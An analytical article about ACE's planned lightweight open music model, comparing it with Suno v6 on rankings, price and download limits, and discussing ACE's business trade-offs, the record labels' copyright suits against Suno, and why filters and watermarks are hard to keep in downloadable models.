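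Outsiders can't easily settle the question. On a fixed set-up, the published model produces the same file every time from the same lyrics, description and seed (the number that determines the random noise). But the technical reference for the online service lists no way to set the seed, so nobody can request the same song from both and compare the files. The practical test would be to give both the same lyrics and have people compare the songs without knowing which is which.

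The score of 1000 is therefore best read as an estimate for the downloadable model. It is probably slightly too high, because a company has little reason to run a worse model on its own service than the one it gives away. The gap between open weights and Suno v6 could be wider than 144 points, but the ranking can't be used to tell how much wider.

### No other open model on the list

ACE-Step and YuE2 are also missing from the older instrumental list. The 量子位 and DoNews reports on ACE's win mention no new open entry, and there is no sign of one up to 5 December. Music 3.0 seems to be the only ranked song model with published weights.

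The absence of ACE-Step and YuE2 from the ranking is weak evidence about their quality. YuE2 doesn't write lyrics, and ACE-Step 1.5, which can, would still need somebody to host it. In 2025, the academic platform *Music Arena* had GPT-4o write lyrics for the first ACE-Step, but the platform's scores come from different voters and older models, so they cannot be placed on the Artificial Analysis scale. Automatic scores are no substitute for listeners' votes either, as the results for ACE-Step 1.5 and YuE2 showed.

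### How much the planned version could lose

ACE Music v1 is 160 points above Music 3.0. The planned open version could lose a large part of that lead and still be the best-ranked open model, if it qualifies for the list and no stronger open model joins it first.

A hypothetical score of 1080 would put the lightweight version halfway between Music 3.0 and the full ACE Music v1. Listeners would then prefer it to Music 3.0 in about 61% of comparisons, to Suno v6 in about 41%, and to the full ACE Music v1 in about 39%. On the November list, it would rank between two models by Mureka, another commercial song generator, and above every model from Google and ElevenLabs.

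There is no evidence that 1080 is the likely score. Music 3.0 has more than 11 billion parameters and scores only 1000, while ACE has promised a lightweight model. ACE's full model shows that the company's data and methods can produce much better songs than MiniMax's, but ACE keeps the model's size secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the quality depends on size. A score of 1010 would also put the planned version first among the ranked open models, but its lead would be within the usual margin of error.

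If ACE enters the planned version in the ranking, it could avoid the uncertainty around Music 3.0 by stating which published files the ranked service runs and what wrote the lyrics.

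## Suno v6 and what an open competitor could change

An open version of ACE Music v1 could sound as good as Suno v6 and still draw few users away from it, because Suno also gives them an app, a place to share songs and, if they pay, permission to sell what they make.

Suno, a Massachusetts start-up, launched v6 on 9 September 2026 as three models. Shulman, its co-founder and chief executive, describes v6 itself as the precise model and v6-wild as less predictable and better for finding ideas. Both require a paid subscription. The third model, v6-mini, is faster and available to everyone.

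Users can edit a v6 song in plain language, such as by asking for a gospel choir in the chorus or a different word in one line. Suno promises that the rest of the song will not change, but its launch post gives no measurements of this. The feature competes with ACE's editable score. A score gives more exact control over notes and chords, but many people would rather ask for a sadder chorus than work out which chord to change.

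Suno developed v6 with Warner Music Group (one of the three major record companies), the music company BMG, and Believe, which distributes independent artists. Warner had sued Suno and settled in November 2025. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that the partnership allows Suno to train on licensed music. Suno also plans products built around individual artists, who can choose whether to take part and get paid if they do.

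By February 2026, more than 100 million people had used Suno and over 2 million were paying for it, according to 网易. Users were making over 7 million songs a day. Annual revenue was about $300 million, more than five times the year before and about twelve times ACE's current revenue. That comes to roughly $12.50 a month per subscriber.

Those counts are ten months old, and Suno has probably grown since. In June it raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). DoNews mistakenly reports the $5.4 billion valuation as the amount raised. In early November, Suno's US App Store listing gained almost 5,900 ratings in a week, according to *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page on the comparison site Tools.us.org.

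### What a song costs

Suno's cheaper plan costs about the same as ACE Music's, but since 3 September Suno has limited how many songs a subscriber can download. The table combines ACE's prices from 量子位 with Suno's prices and limits from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Suno's generation allowances come from its plan description, *Start making music for free*, which predates v6.

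| Plan | Monthly price (if billed yearly) | Songs generated per month | Songs downloaded per month | Lowest price per download, billed monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE Music Creator | $9.90 ($7.90) | 500 | No separate limit reported | 2 cents |
| Suno Pro | $10 ($8) | 500 | 20 | 50 cents |
| Suno Premier | $30 ($24) | 2,000 | 60, plus unlimited downloads from Suno Studio | 50 cents, or less through Studio |

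Suno sells extra downloads to subscribers who reach their limit. Free users get seven downloads in total, for personal use only, while ACE's free users cannot download at all. One download covers every format of a song and its separate instrument tracks, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Subscribers who cancel can still play everything in their library, but the free download limit then applies to them. Suno's terms also forbid users from recording a song as it plays.

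Suno explains in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) that the limits make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk. Some people upload thousands of generated songs to streaming services and use fake plays to collect royalties. Music Business Worldwide reports that one artists' rights coalition has called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory". But Warner had already announced download limits as part of the settlement, so the limits are also a condition of the licence.

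A free model would save most individuals very little. Suppose someone buys a $2,000 graphics card to replace ACE's $9.90 plan:

$$\frac{\$2{,}000}{\$9.90 \text{ per month}} \approx 202 \text{ months} \approx 17 \text{ years}$$

With yearly billing, the card would take 21 years to pay for itself, and it will be obsolete long before then. Making more songs does not shorten that period unless the user needs more than 500 a month, because the plan costs the same up to that limit. Compared with Suno Premier at $30 a month, the card would pay for itself in about five and a half years, which is still a long time for a graphics card.

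Electricity adds little to the cost of a song if the model is fast. If the computer draws 500 watts and power costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a song that takes 10 seconds to generate costs about 0.03 cents. At YuE2's average of 71 seconds, it costs about 0.2 cents. A slow model can cancel the saving. By the earlier estimate, MiniMax Music 3.0 needs more than an hour per song in its 8 GB mode. Even at 200 watts, that would cost 4 cents, twice ACE's price.

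But people who already own a suitable card would save about $119 a year at ACE's monthly price. Buying a card could also save money for anyone who needs songs in bulk. At ACE's prices, 10,000 songs a month would take 20 subscriptions and cost $198 a month, so a $2,000 card would pay for itself in less than a year. At YuE2's speed, the card would finish each month's songs in just over eight days. A game studio, a supplier of background music or the people Suno is trying to keep out might have good reason to make that many.

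ACE-Step 1.5 has been free since February 2026, but it doesn't seem to have forced prices down. Suno has made its plans less generous since then. *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026) lists ElevenLabs' song app at $9.99 a month, so three competing services all charge about $10. A better open model might have more effect, especially if its licence let other companies host it and sell songs for less than 2 cents each. Home users running it for themselves probably won't affect prices much.

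### Privacy and a model that does not change

Someone who runs a model at home does not have to send lyrics or unreleased recordings to a company. This matters to a film composer with a confidentiality agreement or a songwriter hired to write for someone else. Most people evidently do not mind sending them, since Suno has reached 100 million users.

Being able to keep the same model is a more practical advantage. Suno announced that it would retire all its earlier models as v6 rolled out. Users can still extend or remix their old songs, but only with the new models, and Suno warns that the results may sound different. A band that has made half an album with v5.5 cannot use that model for the rest. If the band had a local copy of its model, it could finish the album before trying a new one.

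### Adapting the model

With a LoRA, the small add-on described earlier, a musician can teach an open model a particular style from as few as eight songs. Before v6, Suno also let Pro subscribers tune custom versions of v5.5 on their own audio, and it still offered custom models in November.

Suno's method is easier because it needs no graphics card or installation. But the maker of an add-on has the file and can copy it, share it or combine it with other add-ons. A custom Suno model stays on Suno's servers, and its owner depends on Suno to carry it over when the underlying model changes.

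ACE's founder Guo Jing made a good case for this sort of control when he told 祝 that one-click generators have made quality common and that distinctiveness is now scarce. If he is right, serious musicians will care more about adapting the planned open version than about saving $10 a month. But that version would have to be easy to train, and ACE rates its distilled models as harder to adapt than its other models.

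### Building it into other software

An open model is probably most useful to software developers. The developer of a video editor could add a button that generates a soundtrack on the user's own computer, with no account and no fee per song. A game could generate new music as the player moves through it, if the graphics card had enough spare memory. Developers have already added ACE-Step 1.5 to ComfyUI and professional music software.

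Suno wants people to make and play songs in its own app, so it mostly does not compete to supply music models to developers. MiniMax and ElevenLabs both sell access to their models, so Guo's complaint that other makers of music models do not offer it was too sweeping. But a developer who relies on them pays for every song and has to accept their changes in price and terms.

A non-commercial licence like YuE2's would rule out most of this use. Even with a permissive licence, developers would have little reason to switch from ACE-Step 1.5 unless the new model sounded much better or offered the editable score.

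### Pressure on rivals to release models

A strong open release could push other companies to publish their own models, but there is little sign of this so far. MiniMax released its weights in August and the YuE2 team released theirs in September, both before ACE made its promise. ACE-Step may have influenced them, though neither seems to have said so. NetEase lists Google, Tencent Music, ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies with AI music products. Any of them could afford to give a model away, especially if music is a minor part of its business.

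Suno is very unlikely to release an open model too. Its agreement with Warner limits how many finished songs a subscriber may download, and a partner that insisted on that limit would hardly accept a model that can make unlimited songs on anyone's computer. If ACE's release puts pressure on Suno, Suno is more likely to raise its download limits or improve its editing.

### What Suno has that a free model lacks

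Suno's audience is probably its strongest protection. Its users can publish a song, hear other people's and remix them without leaving the app. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno's copyright wars won't matter* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures, an investor in Suno, sees the real business as a new habit of making music for oneself. Goldman (2026), in *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion*, mentions birthday songs and tributes for hospice patients, but is less sure that they can support a lasting business of that size.

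For someone who wants a birthday song by this evening, the free v6-mini is a much closer rival to Suno's paid plans than any open model, because that person is not going to install a model and check whether it fits on their graphics card. Price does not seem to bother most users. *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* reports that 8 of 100 App Store reviews from late October and early November complained about the subscription price or paid features. That count came from simple keyword rules and probably misses people who had already left over the price, but it does not suggest that many subscribers are waiting for a free alternative.

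The label deals also give Suno a way to offer singers' consent, which ACE could not include in a download. If a well-known singer joins one of Suno's planned artist products, fans will be able to make songs with that singer's permission, whereas an open model could at most imitate the voice.

Suno can also give all its users a new model on the same day. Open models improve piecemeal, through add-ons, smaller copies and new interfaces made by volunteers, and many users never install these. The planned open version might compare well with Suno v6 in December but fall behind Suno's latest model by the summer. ACE would have to keep releasing models to stay close.

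### ACE's own trade-off

ACE could lose customers to the open version, probably mostly from ACE Music, its $9.90 service for the general public. ACE Studio's customers pay for a complete workstation, which 硅星人 describes as having more than 160 voices and 40 instruments, and a free song generator replaces only part of it. They also seem willing to pay. Guo told 祝 that when ACE stopped offering a very cheap plan, people complained loudly but revenue went up.

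ACE Studio already had annual revenue of nearly $20 million in May 2026, long before ACE Music v1 entered the ranking, so the release would put little of ACE's current revenue at risk. If 1,000 people cancelled their $9.90 subscriptions, ACE would lose about half a percent of its monthly revenue. The greater risk is to future revenue, because Guo wants to reach the mass market, where people are more likely to find a free generator good enough.

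With the release, ACE would also lose some of the user feedback it trains on, because people who run the open version at home pay nothing and normally send no feedback. Guo considers that feedback more important in the long run than the money users bring in, and said he would even accept a loss on a customer who helped improve the model.

In return, ACE would get attention from developers, some of whom might become customers. By November, ACE-Step, ACE-Step 1.5 and the first YuE had more than 33,000 GitHub stars between them, according to 量子位. ACE has also had over 2,000 inquiries about plans for companies, schools and teams, including from Sony and the game maker Riot Games. An open model could let such organisations try ACE's technology cheaply before paying for the better version.

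This works only if there is a better version to pay for, which is a good reason to keep the full model closed. If ACE published it under a permissive licence, any company with data-centre graphics cards could sell the same songs for less, without having paid to train the model. ACE would have to compete on its app alone, against companies with far more money for advertising.

ACE would also give away its cost advantage. ACE says that a song from its in-house model, ACEx, costs a fifth as much to produce as one from Suno v5.5, but it is unlikely to know exactly what Suno spends. Suno has since replaced v5.5 with models that it describes as faster.

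ACEx's stated speed of 30 seconds per song on an A100 gives a rough estimate of ACE's own costs. If an A100 rents for $1.20 an hour, a song costs 1 cent, and a subscriber who made all 500 songs would cost ACE about $5, or half the monthly fee. ACE's reported gross margin of about 90% would therefore depend on most customers using much less than they pay for, or on ACE getting its computing power more cheaply. The heaviest users are the least profitable and have the most to gain from the open version, so losing them might not hurt ACE much.

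### The lawsuits against Suno

American courts have not decided whether Suno could legally train on recordings without permission. The major labels filed the main case in June 2024 over 560 recordings. Warner has settled, but Universal and Sony have not. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the two labels sued again on 18 September 2026, nine days after the launch of v6, over another 60,202 recordings. The judge had told them to file a parallel case for these recordings instead of adding them to the first.

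Suno's defence is fair use, a rule in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, what the copying was for and whether it harms the market for the original. In its answer of 20 October, Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights.

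Two other disputes could matter as much as the copying. The labels argue that a flood of generated songs can dilute the market and harm their sales, even if none of those songs resembles theirs. They also argue that Suno broke section 1201, a separate law against bypassing technical locks. YouTube scrambles the addresses of its audio files with what lawyers call a rolling cipher, and the court will have to decide whether this counts as a lock. If it does, Suno could win on fair use and still lose over how it obtained the files.

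A ruling is some way off. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October, Suno asked the judge to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. The same day, the judge set 22 June 2027 as the deadline for the motions that could decide the first case. As recently as June, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) forecast a pivotal ruling in the summer of 2026.

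American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone infringes wilfully. For 60,202 recordings, that comes to about $9 billion, more than Suno's valuation. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, the total would be about $45 million. A settlement may be more likely than either award.

Courts elsewhere have ruled against AI companies. In September, a US appeals court rejected the fair use defence of a company that had copied protected material to build its training data (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The case was not about music, and the ruling does not bind the Massachusetts court hearing the Suno cases. Suno has also lost a case in Europe to GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters (Green, *Humans 1, AI 0*, 2026).

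Musicians still dispute who gets paid after a label grants a licence. In June the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements. More than 1,800 independent artists also support class actions against Suno and its rival Udio.

### What this means for ACE

ACE has said much less about its training data than Suno has had to admit in court. It named only broad categories of data for ACE-Step 1.5 and apparently disclosed nothing about the recordings used to train ACE Music v1. This is not evidence of infringement, but anyone who builds a business on the planned open version would have to trust that ACE did not infringe copyright.

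Although ACE is a Chinese company, labels could sue it in the United States or Europe. Most of ACE Studio's customers are in Europe and North America, and ACE has servers in the United States and Europe, according to 祝. Labels also have more reason to look at ACE now that ACE Music v1 has come first in a well-known ranking.

In the second Suno case, the labels argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). If the court decides that an indirect route can also infringe, distillation might not protect a small model from claims about the recordings used to train the larger model. ACE could then face the same questions about the planned version as about its parent, even if the smaller model never processed those recordings.

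Suno can retire a model, and has announced it will retire all its models before v6. But if a court ordered ACE to withdraw an open model, ACE could delete only the official download. Copies would remain on other websites and on thousands of private computers.

### Why safeguards do not survive a download

On a hosted service, every request passes through the company's computers. Suno can compare an uploaded recording with known songs and check lyrics before its model runs. It can also mark the finished audio so that streaming services recognise it, and close the account of anyone who repeatedly tries to evade its rules. If users find a gap in a filter, Suno can fix it for everyone the same day.

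These checks are mostly separate programs placed before and after the model. ACE could include similar ones in an open release, but the user would control the computer that runs them. Removing a filter may take no more than deleting a few lines of code. ACE would not see the requests and would have no accounts to close. The licence could forbid misuse, but ACE would have to find the offender and go to court to enforce it.

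A few protections would last longer. A model that never learned to connect a singer's name with a voice cannot imitate that singer on request, so careful choice of training data helps even after release. But a user could still train an add-on to imitate the singer, using eight of their songs. Developers can also build a watermark, an inaudible signal that identifies generated audio, into the network that produces the sound. This is harder to remove than a watermark added by a separate program, though someone with the weights can retrain or replace that network.

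The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to put machine-readable marks in generated content, and services already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover this duty. ACE could comply by turning marking on by default, which would at least label the songs of users who leave it on.

### The case for release and the labels' objections

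The labels' first objection to open models concerns consent and payment. A hosted service can count its songs, share its income with artists and remove those who want to leave. Once a model is downloaded, its maker earns nothing from its use to share with artists, and artists cannot withdraw from it. Labels also fear that cheap songs will crowd out recordings by people, and an open model has no download limit. One RTX 4090 running at YuE2's speed could produce about 1,200 songs a day, while a Suno Pro subscriber can download 20 a month.

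If only hosted services could make good songs, a few companies and their label partners would decide what musicians may do with the technology. The recent changes at Suno show how quickly the terms can change. Udio went further after settling with Universal and switched off all downloads, so its users can no longer take their songs elsewhere. An open model gives musicians an alternative when this happens. It also lets researchers test for songs the model has memorised without asking the developer for access, and labels could use such tests too.

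The harm the planned version would add depends on what people can already download. Streaming fraud needs large numbers of passable songs, and ACE-Step 1.5 can already make one in seconds, so a better model would do little to increase fraud. Imitation of particular singers is a more serious concern because a convincing copy depends on vocal quality, which is ACE Music v1's greatest strength. A lightweight version closer to the full model would be more useful to musicians but would also make this concern more serious.

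ACE could answer some of the objections before it releases the model. It could name the companies that licensed music to it, give the share of the training data that came from each source, and report how often the model reproduces known melodies or voices. The labels would probably still object, but developers would better understand the risk they were taking.
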